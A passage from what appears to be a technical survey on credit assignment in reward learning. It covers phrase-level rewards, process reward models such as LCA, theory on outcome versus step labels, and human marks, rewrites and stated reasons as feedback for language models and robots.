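A new phrase starts wherever the language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by its entropy, exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, the later parts of the name "bristlecone pines" are easy to predict from the beginning, but the word after the name is not. Some phrases have about twenty tokens.

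The labels are still people's choices between whole answers. The learner averages the phrase rewards in each answer and puts the averages into the Bradley-Terry formula. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, where the preferred answers seemed to contain more useful phrases, such as the name of the oldest species of tree. Each comparison pushes all the phrase rewards within an answer up or down by the same amount, so this method too relies on varied examples to learn different rewards for different phrases.

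In policy training, the method sums the phrase rewards instead of averaging them, which can change the best policy. Suppose one answer has two phrases worth 1 each and another has five worth 0.6 each. The first has the higher average (1 against 0.6), but the second has the higher sum (3 against 2). A policy trained on the sum would learn to write the longer answer, although the reward model predicts that people prefer the shorter one.

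Yin and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the typical reward at each position in an answer and dividing by the typical spread. An average phrase then adds roughly zero, so padding an answer with such phrases no longer raises its total reward. But the corrected sums can still rank answers differently from the averages, so the policy that maximizes one may not maximize the other. The last step divides each phrase's reward equally among its tokens, which is harmless because it does not change the total.

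The reported results for phrase-level rewards are competitive with those for whole-answer and token-level rewards on three chatbot benchmarks. These benchmarks score finished answers, so they do not test whether the right phrases got the credit.

### From checked answers to scores for reasoning steps

For mathematics problems, developers often don't need people's preferences, because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. The label is still a single category for the whole answer, either correct or incorrect. A process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, can learn from these labels. People can instead check every step, but their labels are expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the early gain from checking each step at about 8 per cent.

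*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of turning outcomes into step scores. The first trains a model so that the sum or average of its step scores predicts the outcome. ImplicitPRM, for example, uses the same log-ratios as DPO but trains them on correct and incorrect solutions. The second, which Math-Shepherd uses, has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and scores the step by how often the model gets the right answer.

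These completions, called rollouts, measure how likely success is after a step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step looks bad if it leads to a difficult calculation and, say, only 4 of 16 rollouts succeed. Rollouts can also make a mistaken step look good, if the model usually corrects the mistake later.

### The weakest link

Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), a method by Jia, Fang and colleagues, treats a solution as correct only if all its steps are. Its network processes the solution once and outputs, after each step t, the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. An error stays in every later prefix, so the correct probabilities would be 0 before the first error and 1 from that step on.

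In one example, the task is to count the ways to seat 14 delegates from three countries in a row with each country's delegates together. The solution sets up the problem correctly but calculates 6 × 518,400 as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The network's error probabilities after the four steps are 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99, so it correctly locates the error in the third step.

Training has to combine these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. Taking the highest follows directly from the rule, but it failed. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the network can predict the outcome from that prefix alone. In the experiment, the probabilities stayed close to 0 until the final step and then jumped, and accuracy at finding errors improved at first and then fell sharply.

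LCA uses a weighted average instead, with higher weights for steps where an error seems more likely:

P(solution is wrong) = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t / α) / Σ exp(p_j / α).

The temperature α determines how strongly the highest probabilities dominate. For the example with the delegates:

| Rule | Weights of the four steps | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55 |
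| LCA with α = 1 | 0.15, 0.14, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.73 |
| LCA with α = 0.2 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Highest only | 0, 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.99 |

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the combined probability and the outcome. A wrong final answer pushes up the third step's error probability 2.3 times as strongly as the first step's when α = 1, and about 70 times as strongly when α = 0.2. A right final answer pushes all the steps' error probabilities down. Correct early steps appear in solutions with right and wrong final answers, so the downward pushes on their error probabilities can cancel the upward ones.

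The weights depend on the network's guesses, which can be wrong early in training. If the learner also adjusted the weights to reduce the loss, a high guess would get an extra push upwards and a low one might get pushed down, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. LCA therefore holds the weights fixed while computing each update, then recalculates them from the new probabilities. In one test, this raised the average score on the benchmark described below from 62.5 to 64.3.

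Jia, Fang and colleagues also prove that, if α is small enough, only the true error labels minimize the expected loss. The proof assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when it contains an error, and that correct prefixes appear often enough in right solutions compared with wrong ones. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, long passages rarely recur word for word, so the network must generalize from similar ones.

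### How well LCA finds errors

The main experiments used 445,000 mathematics solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset, with only the correctness of the final answer as a label. ProcessBench then tested whether the models could find the first error in a solution, as marked by people. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, and is high only if both are. In a second test, models chose the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems in the MATH-500 collection. All figures in the table are averages in per cent, and 3B and 7B refer to the number of parameters (in billions) of the underlying model:

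| Method | How it gets step scores | First errors, 3B | First errors, 7B | Best solution chosen, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | Log-ratios | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | Rollouts, corrected for noise | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| OmegaPRM | Rollouts with tree search | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| PQM | Ranking of steps, using rollouts | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
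| LCA | Weakest link | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |

LCA had the best average in every column and needed no rollouts. Its lead was substantial on the smaller model, but on the larger one PQM came close and did better on the two hardest of the four problem sets. LCA's lead in choosing solutions was also small. Picking the most common answer scored 50.2 per cent, which beat two of the process reward models.

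LCA still misses most errors in solutions to difficult problems. On the hardest set, the 7B model recognized 85 per cent of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 11 per cent of the faulty ones. The experimenters chose α = 1 because it worked best on one of the four ProcessBench sets, so this choice did use human step labels. They tuned several competing methods on the same set.

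Results were much better with cleaner labels. In a test with another model, Jia, Fang and colleagues took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error, and reduced the marks on each solution to one label, "contains an error" or "contains none". With α = 0.2, LCA reached an average F1 of 64.3, close to the score of a model trained on all the step labels. On reasoning about subjects such as law, physics and psychology, LCA scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for training on step labels.

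These comparisons are better evidence than the main table that a model can learn where errors are from one label per solution, because each pair of models learned from the same solutions. But the labels did not come from automatic checks of final answers, which would mark a solution correct if it reached the right answer despite a mistake. When the experimenters imitated this by replacing 20 per cent of the correct solutions with faulty ones labelled "correct", the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

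The weakest-link rule fits solutions that go straight from the question to the answer. Reasoning models often backtrack to correct mistakes, so a good solution can contain errors. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest removing the abandoned parts before scoring each step, but they have not tested this. The rule would also be hard to apply to human preferences, since people may prefer an answer with one weak sentence to a bland answer with none.

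### Are outcome labels enough in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step labels have no large statistical advantage. Their main theorem is that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant behaviour, learning a good policy from outcomes is no harder than learning one from step labels, except for a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

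Coverage measures how often the data contain the behaviour of the policies that the learner might choose. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the recorded agent chose at random. Any particular sequence appears in only 1 in 1,024 recordings, but each option at a given step appears in half of them. The theorem requires good coverage only of single steps, not of whole sequences, as researchers had traditionally feared outcome labels would require. Single-step coverage is much easier to achieve if different sequences lead to the same states.

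In text generation, the state includes everything written so far, so the state before the last token already contains almost the whole answer. Covering that state is as hard as covering the whole sequence. The theorem still limits the advantage of step labels in this case, but good coverage is unlikely with either step labels or whole-answer labels. In practice, models rely on similarities between different texts, which this simple measure of coverage ignores.

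A polynomial factor can also be expensive. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step solution could require up to 400 times as many labels, whereas labelling every step would cost only 20 times as much per solution. The theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage, but a developer cannot use it to decide which labels to buy.

Results about automatic outcome checks do not necessarily apply to human ratings of whole answers, because the two give different types of label. An automatic check gives the return itself, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It therefore resembles the sum labels in the theory of segment feedback, where longer segments did little harm to the learned policy. A person's "good" or "bad" can be the same for answers with very different returns, and in that theory the harm from such labels grew exponentially with segment length.

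Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that, when a checker or rollouts are available, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. For example, if 12 of 16 rollouts from just before a step succeed, and 4 of 16 from just after it do, the step's estimated advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. As in RED, the advantages add up to the final outcome minus a number that depends only on the prompt, so they leave the best policy unchanged.

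This partly supports using the rollouts that LCA was designed to replace. A correct step that leads into a difficult calculation should get a low reward if the aim is to train a policy that solves more problems, but a high score if the aim is to show a reader where the proof goes wrong. The theorem concerns the first aim, so it does not show how many step labels a model needs to find errors.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats the value of step labels for training a verifier as a separate theoretical question. Its verifier learns either from a label for every step or from the final answer alone, then judges whether a whole chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. In its example of a legal compliance assistant, an expert or another model would have to label 12 steps instead of giving one verdict. But the verifier still gives only one judgment per chain, so it could be accurate without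 identifying the faulty step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if step labels do better in experiments, the algorithms that learn from outcomes are the likely cause. The tests of LCA on identical solutions are consistent with this, since a better way of combining step scores nearly closed the gap. These tests used clean labels and solutions that usually had at most a few dozen steps.

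## Does it help when people mark the good and bad parts?

People who judge a clip or an answer often know which part decided their verdict. Someone who rejects a clip because the robot arm knocked over a cup can mark that moment, and a reader who dislikes one paragraph can highlight it. These marks directly give the learner the information that attention weights and similar methods are meant to infer.

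### How marks enter training

The simplest method treats each marked part as a segment with its own label. Suppose a clip has three parts, in which the arm approaches a cup, grasps it and knocks it over, and the reward model gives each part a return of 1. If a person labels the whole clip "bad", the loss pushes all three returns down with a strength of 0.95, because the model gave that label a probability of only 5 per cent. If the person labels the parts good, good and bad, the loss pushes the first two returns up with a strength of 0.27 and the third down with a strength of 0.73. Separate labels can therefore push the parts in different directions, which a single label for the whole clip can never do, but the steps within each part still share one label.

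A second method keeps the choice between two clips and gives the marked steps more weight, much as search-based weighting does with expert-like steps. But a weight has no sign, so if the person prefers a clip despite the knock, the knock's reward rises more than any other step's. The learner can avoid this by giving the marks their own term in the loss:

L = L_choice + λ L_marks.

Here L_choice is the usual loss for comparisons, L_marks is the loss for the labels on parts, and λ sets how much the marks count.

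Another option is to train a separate reward model for each type of error. Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues did this for language models in 2023, using people's labels for errors in individual sentences. The learner then has to weight the scores and add them up. Suppose a sentence gets −1 for accuracy and +1 for relevance. The total is −1 if accuracy counts twice as much as relevance, and +1 if relevance counts twice as much as accuracy. The error labels do not determine these weights, so someone has to set them or learn them from choices between whole answers.

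Finally, a person or a language model can rewrite only the marked part. The original and the revision then form a new preference pair that differs in one place. When DPO trains on this pair, most of the training signal falls on the edited part. DPO sums a log-ratio over the tokens of each answer and compares the two sums. Tokens before the edit follow the same text in both answers, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel, while tokens after the edit follow slightly different text, so theirs mostly cancel.

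### Good and bad segments of a trajectory

Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* presents ARC, an early algorithm for robots that used the first of these methods. ARC shows a person one trajectory at a time. The person marks the points where the behaviour turns from good to bad or back, and labels each stretch in between.

The labels in ARC refer to decisions and not to returns. "Good" means that every action in the stretch was optimal, and "bad" means that none was. Write Q(s, a) for the highest expected return after action a in state s, under the reward function that the learner is considering. The probability that a is optimal is then

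p = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b)),

where the sum covers all available actions and α expresses how far the learner trusts the labels. A step in a good stretch contributes p to the likelihood, and a step in a bad stretch contributes 1 − p.

Suppose four actions lead to returns of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and α is 1. Their probabilities of being optimal are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so this reward function predicts "good" for the first action with probability 0.53 and "bad" for the second with probability 0.80. "Good" usually gives the learner more information. If all four actions are equally likely to be optimal beforehand, "good" carries 2 bits and "bad" only 0.4, because "bad" still leaves three candidates.

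Like Dueling Posterior Sampling, ARC keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws several reward functions, computes the best trajectory for each, and shows the person the trajectory whose marks would, in expectation, change the distribution most. Each trajectory follows a consistent goal, so it should be easier to judge than a series of unrelated movements.

Cui and Niekum tested ARC with a simulated expert that knew the optimal policy, and left a study with real people for later. In one set of tests, the agent moved through 8 by 8 grids with between 8 and 48 features. The experimenters generated 100 random grids for each number of features. In another, a robot had to place an object near two others on a table. They compared ARC with two alternatives:

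- One showed the expert randomly chosen trajectories and received the same kind of marks.
- The other asked for the best action in each of the states where the learner was least certain.

In the grids with 48 features, ARC learned much faster per round than the method that used random trajectories, and slowly caught up with the method in which the expert labelled single actions. It did better than both per unit of labelling effort, because the expert could label an eight-step trajectory by marking only about two boundaries. In the object task, ARC was ahead of both after five rounds.

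The measure of effort counts placing one boundary as equal to naming the best action in one state. This may understate the effort ARC requires, since a person has to watch the whole trajectory before placing any boundary. But people may also find it hard to name the best action for a robot in a single state without context.

A larger limitation is that none of the competing methods learned from a single overall label per trajectory. The results suggest that marking stretches of a trajectory can take less effort than labelling single actions, but they don't show how much the marks add to an overall label.

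Real people might also mark steps less precisely than the simulated expert. Suppose someone marks three steps as bad, and under a candidate reward function the three actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being optimal. If "bad" means that all three were wrong, the mark has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.008. If it means that at least one was wrong, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.84. ARC uses the first interpretation, so it would nearly rule out this reward function, even if the person had only meant the third step. Lowering α reduces the damage from wrong labels, and in the experiments it improved the results when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

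### Highlights added to a choice

People can also mark parts in addition to choosing between two clips. Holk (2025), in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that learning from choices alone treats a preferred trajectory as if the person preferred all of it, which can make the learner credit the wrong features. The thesis therefore introduces highlights, with which people show on the trajectory which part was good and which was bad. (*PREDILECT* (2024) derives such highlights from people's written comments.)

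A choice and a highlight provide different information. Suppose clip 1 contains a good grasp and a slow approach, clip 2 contains a poor grasp and a fast approach, and the person highlights all four parts correctly. The highlights show which parts were good, but only the choice between the clips shows whether the better grasp outweighs the slower approach. In the combined loss above, L_choice sets the difference between the two totals, and L_marks helps divide each total among the steps.

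Highlighting takes extra effort, and Holk's thesis describes a trade-off between how informative feedback is and how efficiently people can give it. A fair test would therefore give annotators the same amount of time with or without highlighting, so that those who don't highlight can label more pairs. The thesis also covers methods that need no extra effort from annotators, such as choosing more varied clips for them to compare.

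### Human labels on reasoning steps

Mathematical reasoning suits this kind of feedback well because a written solution already has separate steps. Judging whether a step is correct also depends less on taste than judging whether a paragraph is well written. A person can label each step right or wrong, and a process reward model can learn directly from those labels.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) cites Uesato et al. (2022) and Lightman et al. (2024) as evidence that labels on intermediate steps improve generalization. Their work made human step labels the natural standard for automatic methods to match.

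Later results suggest that process reward models may not need such detailed labels for training. In the tests of LCA described earlier, one clean label per solution worked nearly as well as a label for every step. But those clean labels came from people who had checked the steps, so annotators may still need to check them even though the learner didn't need to be given the location of the error.

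Human step labels are also still useful for testing, as in ProcessBench. A test set needs far fewer labels than a training set, so it is more practical to have people mark it carefully.

### Marking and rewriting long answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment with marks from real people. The experiment used long answers to difficult questions about a document, because readers often like some parts of such an answer and dislike others. The documents were restaurant and business reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, wrote two answers to each.

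Four annotators highlighted the passages, or spans, that they liked or disliked, picked reasons for each one from a list, and then chose the better answer. Across 277 annotated answers, they marked 1,303 disliked spans (an average of 4.7 per answer) and 145 liked spans (0.5 per answer).

The same small Llama model then revised its own answers. It received the document, the original answer and one annotator's marks and reasons, and had to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. For a question about a restaurant reviewer's expectations, the model had originally inferred from a complaint that the reviewer expected generous toppings on nachos. Its revision added that much of the enjoyment comes from having every chip well covered.

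An answer with five disliked spans therefore led to a chain of six versions. A program compared successive versions and rejected chains in which the model had changed several places at once. CH-Wang and colleagues used the chains to build different kinds of preference pairs:

- A *first edit* pairs the original answer with the version in which only the first disliked span has changed.
- A *full rewrite* pairs the original answer with the final version.
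- *Stepwise edits* pair each version with the next, so five disliked spans produce five pairs.

The researchers trained a copy of the Llama model on each kind of pair, and another on the annotators' plain choices between two original answers. Four people then made 263 comparisons in total between the models' answers to 40 new prompts. A judge based on GPT-4 made another 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

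The results are Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means a model should win ten times as often as it loses. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference from the model trained on all stepwise edits.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference, human judges | Elo, automatic judge | Difference, automatic judge |
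|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Imitation of final versions | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Plain choices | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
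| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

With human judges, the model trained on all stepwise edits led the one trained on plain choices by 169 points, so it should win about 73 per cent of direct comparisons. The interval is wide, corresponding to win rates from 51 to 81 per cent. The difference was larger with the automatic judge, and the interval much narrower, so the improvement is probably real.

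### What caused the improvement?

Training on separate edits contributed little to this improvement. Training on full rewrites, which don't show the learner which change fixed which fault, gained 147 of the 169 points. The remaining 22 points correspond to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, and their interval includes zero. CH-Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the stepwise approach outperforms full rewrites, but acknowledge in their results that the difference is not statistically significant.

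The sample of stepwise edits is somewhat better evidence for localized training. Each of its pairs fixes only one fault, while a full rewrite fixes 4.7 on average, yet a model trained on stepwise edits did about as well as one trained on the same number of full rewrites. A model may therefore learn more from each fix when a pair contains fewer of them.

First edits also fix one fault per pair, but they scored lower than the sample, by 95 points with human judges and 167 with the automatic judge. They cover only the first fault in each answer, so the model trains on fewer kinds of correction. In the sample, many pairs also start from an answer that the model has already partly improved.

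CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking even one span per answer could work well. The sample is weak evidence for this, because the revising model read all of an annotator's marks before making any edits. It would have less information if the annotator marked only one span.

The models in the comparison with plain choices also had different starting points. All the models that learned from edits had first learned to imitate the final versions, but the one that learned from plain choices started from the original Llama model. Imitation alone made no difference to the ratings (1377 against 1383), so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It might still have prepared the models to learn more from the edits. Training on plain choices after the same imitation stage would have tested this.

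The experimenters also trained the models with different loss functions, choosing the best of four for each kind of data on separate validation prompts. DPO worked best for plain choices but sometimes failed completely on stepwise edits. This can happen when two answers are nearly identical, because training may lower the probability of both. The best loss for edits was APO-down, a DPO variant suited to pairs that differ only slightly. An edit shows where the preferred answer is better, but the model needs a suitable loss to benefit from that information.

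The most important missing comparison is a revision without human marks. The Llama model wrote every improvement, and it might have improved its answers almost as much if asked only to fix their weaknesses. Another useful control would place the marks at random. Without such tests, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the annotators' marks and how much from the model's ability to revise. CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tried letting a language model supply the marks.

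Some edits may also make an answer worse. An intermediate version can mix two styles or inconsistent goals until later edits fix the rest. The training still treats each version as better than the one before, although no person compared them.

The experiment's main limitation for studying credit assignment is that it learned no separate reward function and tested only complete answers. A model can write better answers without having learned which parts of the old ones were bad. The researchers could use their own data to check whether the model learned this, by computing the token credits described earlier for DPO. If training assigned credit correctly, these credits should be lower inside the disliked spans of new answers than in the surrounding text.

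### When annotators mark different parts

All four annotators labelled the same 100 items, which made it possible to measure how well they agreed. For their choices between answers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47. This statistic is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agree on about 74 per cent of pairs, assuming they choose each answer equally often and so would agree on half by chance. Their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

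CH-Wang and colleagues reply that a missing mark is not a disagreement. The instructions did not ask annotators to find every fault or tell them how many spans to mark, and one annotator might well endorse another's marks if asked. Comparing exact spans also understates agreement. If one person highlights a whole paragraph and another leaves out its first sentence, their spans differ, but they may object to the same thing.

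This reply is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators whether they agreed with each other's marks. Asking them would be a simple test, and so would counting how many marked words overlap. If annotators rejected many of each other's marks, the differences would reflect conflicting preferences, and training on all the marks could pull the model in opposite directions.

Even if every mark is valid, unmarked text is hard to use safely. Suppose each annotator marks 40 per cent of the faults in an answer. A reward model that treats all unmarked sentences as good would then learn the wrong label for the other 60 per cent. Treating unmarked text as unlabelled is safer, but then the annotators in this study would have supplied nine bad examples for every good one. A reward model trained only on those could fit most of them by giving every passage a low score. Rewriting the answer avoids both problems,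 because the unmarked text is nearly the same in the original and the rewrite.

The marks in this study were also fairly long. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, or about 79 words per span. The total may count some words more than once, because some annotators may have liked and disliked overlapping passages. Still, a typical span covered several sentences, and a reward model that learned from these spans directly would have to divide each label among about a hundred tokens.

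### Is marking worth the time?

Annotators spent an average of 455 seconds on a pair of answers with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose between the answers. Marking therefore added 36 seconds, or 9 per cent, which is surprisingly little because a pair received about 10 marks and 40 ticked reasons on average. If choosing had still taken 419 seconds, each mark and its reasons would have taken 3.5 seconds.

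More likely, marking replaced some of the thinking that a plain choice requires. To choose between two long answers, annotators have to read both carefully and remember what was wrong with each. CH-Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and cite research from 2007 which found that writing down the reasons for a judgement adds little work.

The same saving is unlikely with short robot clips. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people needed only three to five seconds to compare two clips. A single 3.5-second mark would nearly double that time, and the learner might gain more from a second comparison. Marking seems most worthwhile when reading or watching already takes most of the annotator's time.

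The full procedure also produces more training pairs. A plain choice gives one pair in 419 seconds, while marking gives an average of 10.4 pairs in 455 seconds, so each pair takes about a tenth of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, and their results support this. Training on 1,303 stepwise edits instead of a sample of 277 raised the human-judged rating by only 14 points.

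The extra 9 per cent of annotation time raised the rating from 1465 to 1634, because annotators who skipped the marking would have produced only plain choices, which rate 1465. The paper measures the rise from 1612 instead, but that is the rating for full rewrites, which need the same marks.

Annotators might be able to mark a single answer without comparing it to another, or skip marking the spans they like, since the revising model did not rewrite those. People could also write the corrections themselves, which would remove the doubt about the model's revisions, but editing takes more effort than highlighting.

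Whether marks are worth collecting also depends on their purpose. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset of people's choices, scores and comments, and measures how much each kind of feedback helps to recover the annotators' combined preference between two answers. The choices contained most of the necessary information, and the scores and comments added only a little. This is unsurprising, since the target was itself a preference between whole answers. The survey also points out that finding where a chain of reasoning goes wrong requires more detailed feedback.

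### Faults that lie in no single part

Some faults aren't in any one part of an answer. An answer about a medicine can leave out a dangerous side effect even if every sentence in it is correct. If two paragraphs contradict each other, either could be the one to change. Repetition is similar, because the second statement is a fault only if the first is there.

Annotators can still mark a passage for what it leaves out. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the reasons for marking a span include that it is one-sided, lacks depth or seems incomplete. Such a mark helps a model revise the text because it suggests where to add something, but it can mislead a reward model. If a reader highlights a correct sentence because a warning should have followed it, the reward model may learn to give that sentence a low reward wherever it appears.

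Annotators in the study could also tick reasons for liking or disliking a whole answer. But the revising model's instructions covered only the marked spans and the reasons attached to them, so a fault that nobody attached to a span could remain in the final version.

The same problem occurs with robots. If an arm hovers beside a drawer for ten seconds and never opens it, the failure doesn't happen at any particular moment. ARC can handle this case because it evaluates decisions, and hovering is the wrong decision at every step. A learner that treats marks as returns has more difficulty, because the clip only lacks the reward for opening the drawer and contains no event that deserves a negative reward.

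Keeping an overall choice alongside the marks solves part of this problem. If readers prefer the answer with the warning, L_choice lowers the total for the answer without it relative to the total for the answer with it. However, a reward model that only adds up sentence rewards can do this only by lowering the reward for correct sentences or raising the reward for the warning. A separate reward for the whole answer would let the learner penalize an omission without lowering the reward for any sentence.

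## Does it help when people give reasons or name features?

A mark on a clip shows where something went well or badly, while a reason, such as "it kept away from the obstacle", shows which feature of the behaviour mattered. If the learner can measure that feature at every step, the reason also helps to locate the credit, which should go to the steps where the feature changed.

Suppose a robot drives past an obstacle, and the reward for each step is one weight times the robot's speed plus another weight times its distance from the obstacle. Two clips are the same except that in clip 1 the robot drives one unit faster in the first step and stays one unit further from the obstacle in the fourth. If 73 per cent of people choose clip 1, the two weights add up to 1. As with states A and B, we cannot tell from the choices how much of this total belongs to each weight.

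Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use a simple formula to simulate people's reasons. For each feature j, Δ_j is the feature's weight times the difference in that feature between the clips. A person who prefers clip 1 names feature j with probability exp(Δ_j) / Σ exp(Δ_k). For the two clips above, this gives:

| Weights for speed and clearance | Probability of choosing clip 1 | Probability of naming clearance |
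|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

If one person names clearance, the odds that all the credit belongs to the fourth step (second row) rather than the first step (first row) rise by a factor of 2.7.

Reasons add the most information when good features occur together. If the robot in clip 1 had been slower but further from the obstacle, the choice alone would have shown that clearance outweighed speed.

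### Learning from ordinary comments

Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, developed a way to learn a reward from whatever people choose to write. They built a game in which a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes. An object's colour determines whether its value is positive or negative, and its shape determines how large that value is. Only the teacher sees these values, and sends the learner a chat message after each round.

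The method reduces each message to a number for its sentiment and the features it is about. "Good job" is about everything the learner collected in that round. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" is about a single feature. The learner then uses linear regression to find the feature weights that best explain the sentiment, starting from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25 for each weight.

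Suppose the learner has collected one light-blue square and one pink circle. If the teacher praises the round with a sentiment of 17, the regression estimates both objects at 16.3, with a variance of 13 each. As in the earlier regression for states A and B, the learner can't tell which object deserved the praise. If the teacher instead writes that light-blue squares are valuable, with a sentiment of 13, the estimate for the square becomes 12.7 and its variance falls to 0.5.

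A second version of the learner also learns from what the teacher does not mention. After each message, it lowers the weight of every feature the message leaves out, on the assumption that people name the features that matter. It also treats a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise.

Sumers and colleagues paired 148 people with one of three artificial learners for ten rounds. The score is the percentage of the highest possible score that the learner achieved:

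| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Regression on what the message says | 34.7 |
| Regression that also interprets omissions | 42.8 |
| Neural network trained on earlier games | 35.0 |
| Human learners, from an earlier experiment | 44.3 |

The second learner came close to the human learners, although the humans could also see their score after each round. In a separate test, the learners received only one kind of message at a time. The learner that interpreted omissions scored 58.2 with descriptions of features and 50.4 with praise or criticism of a whole round. The simpler learner scored almost the same with both (40.6 and 38.7, respectively). Naming a feature therefore helped mainly when the learner also assumed that the unnamed features mattered less.

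### What people leave unsaid

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to pairwise choices. Its system asks which of two items a person prefers, then asks the same question about individual features, such as "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" The training loss is a weighted average of the usual loss for choices between items and a similar loss for choices between features.

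The system also prompts the person to name the features that were important for the choice. It treats the others as irrelevant and creates new training pairs by swapping their values between the two items while keeping the person's label. Suppose someone prefers clip 1 in the driving example and mentions only clearance. Swapping the speeds produces a pair in which the preferred clip has more clearance but is slower, which makes it possible to separate the two weights. If both start at 0, training on both pairs raises the weight for clearance and leaves the weight for speed at 0.

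The number of new pairs grows quickly. If a mushroom has six features and the person names one, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one answer can produce 32 labelled pairs. But the extra 31 depend on the assumption that the unnamed features did not matter.

That assumption can produce wrong labels. Suppose a person names the most important feature, which contributes 2 to the difference in reward, and three unnamed features contribute 1 each. If the system swaps the three unnamed features between the two items, the difference becomes 2 − 3 = −1. The person would now choose the other item, but the new training label still marks the first as preferred.

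Peng and colleagues tested their method on choices between single items, with rewards that were weighted sums of known features. They chose this setting, a linear contextual bandit, partly because it avoids credit assignment over time. In the first task, a simulated teacher compared mushrooms. The full method needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Removing either the feature comparisons or the swaps made it slightly worse. The method also did better than learning from choices alone on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the important features from people's written descriptions.

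In a further study, 36 people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms, with 12 people for each kind of question. The results matched the simulations. People who compared every feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only chose between mushrooms. Adding descriptions of the important features did not significantly increase time or frustration, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate increase.

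The experimenters gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. The study therefore shows that people can accurately report reasons they already know, but it does not test whether they know the reasons for their own preferences.

### From a comment to a moment

Unlike these methods, *PREDILECT* has to find a moment in a recording, in this case a robot clip. After choosing between two clips, a person can write why. GPT-4 takes the comment and a list of features the researchers chose, and returns each relevant feature, whether the person liked the robot's behaviour in that respect, and whether the feature was high or low. One participant wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". GPT-4 turned this into approval of a large distance to people and a low speed.

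A separate program searches the preferred clip for the stretch where each feature is highest or lowest, depending on the comment. Training minimizes the usual loss for the choice, and also raises the rewards in stretches the person liked and lowers them in stretches the person disliked. Written comments therefore serve as highlights like those in the previous section, but nobody has to mark the clip.

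However, the most extreme moment may not be the one the person meant. If the robot starts in an empty corridor and later steers carefully around someone, its distance to people is largest at the start, so the search would credit the empty corridor instead of the careful steering. Looking for the steps where the two clips differ most in the named feature might work better.

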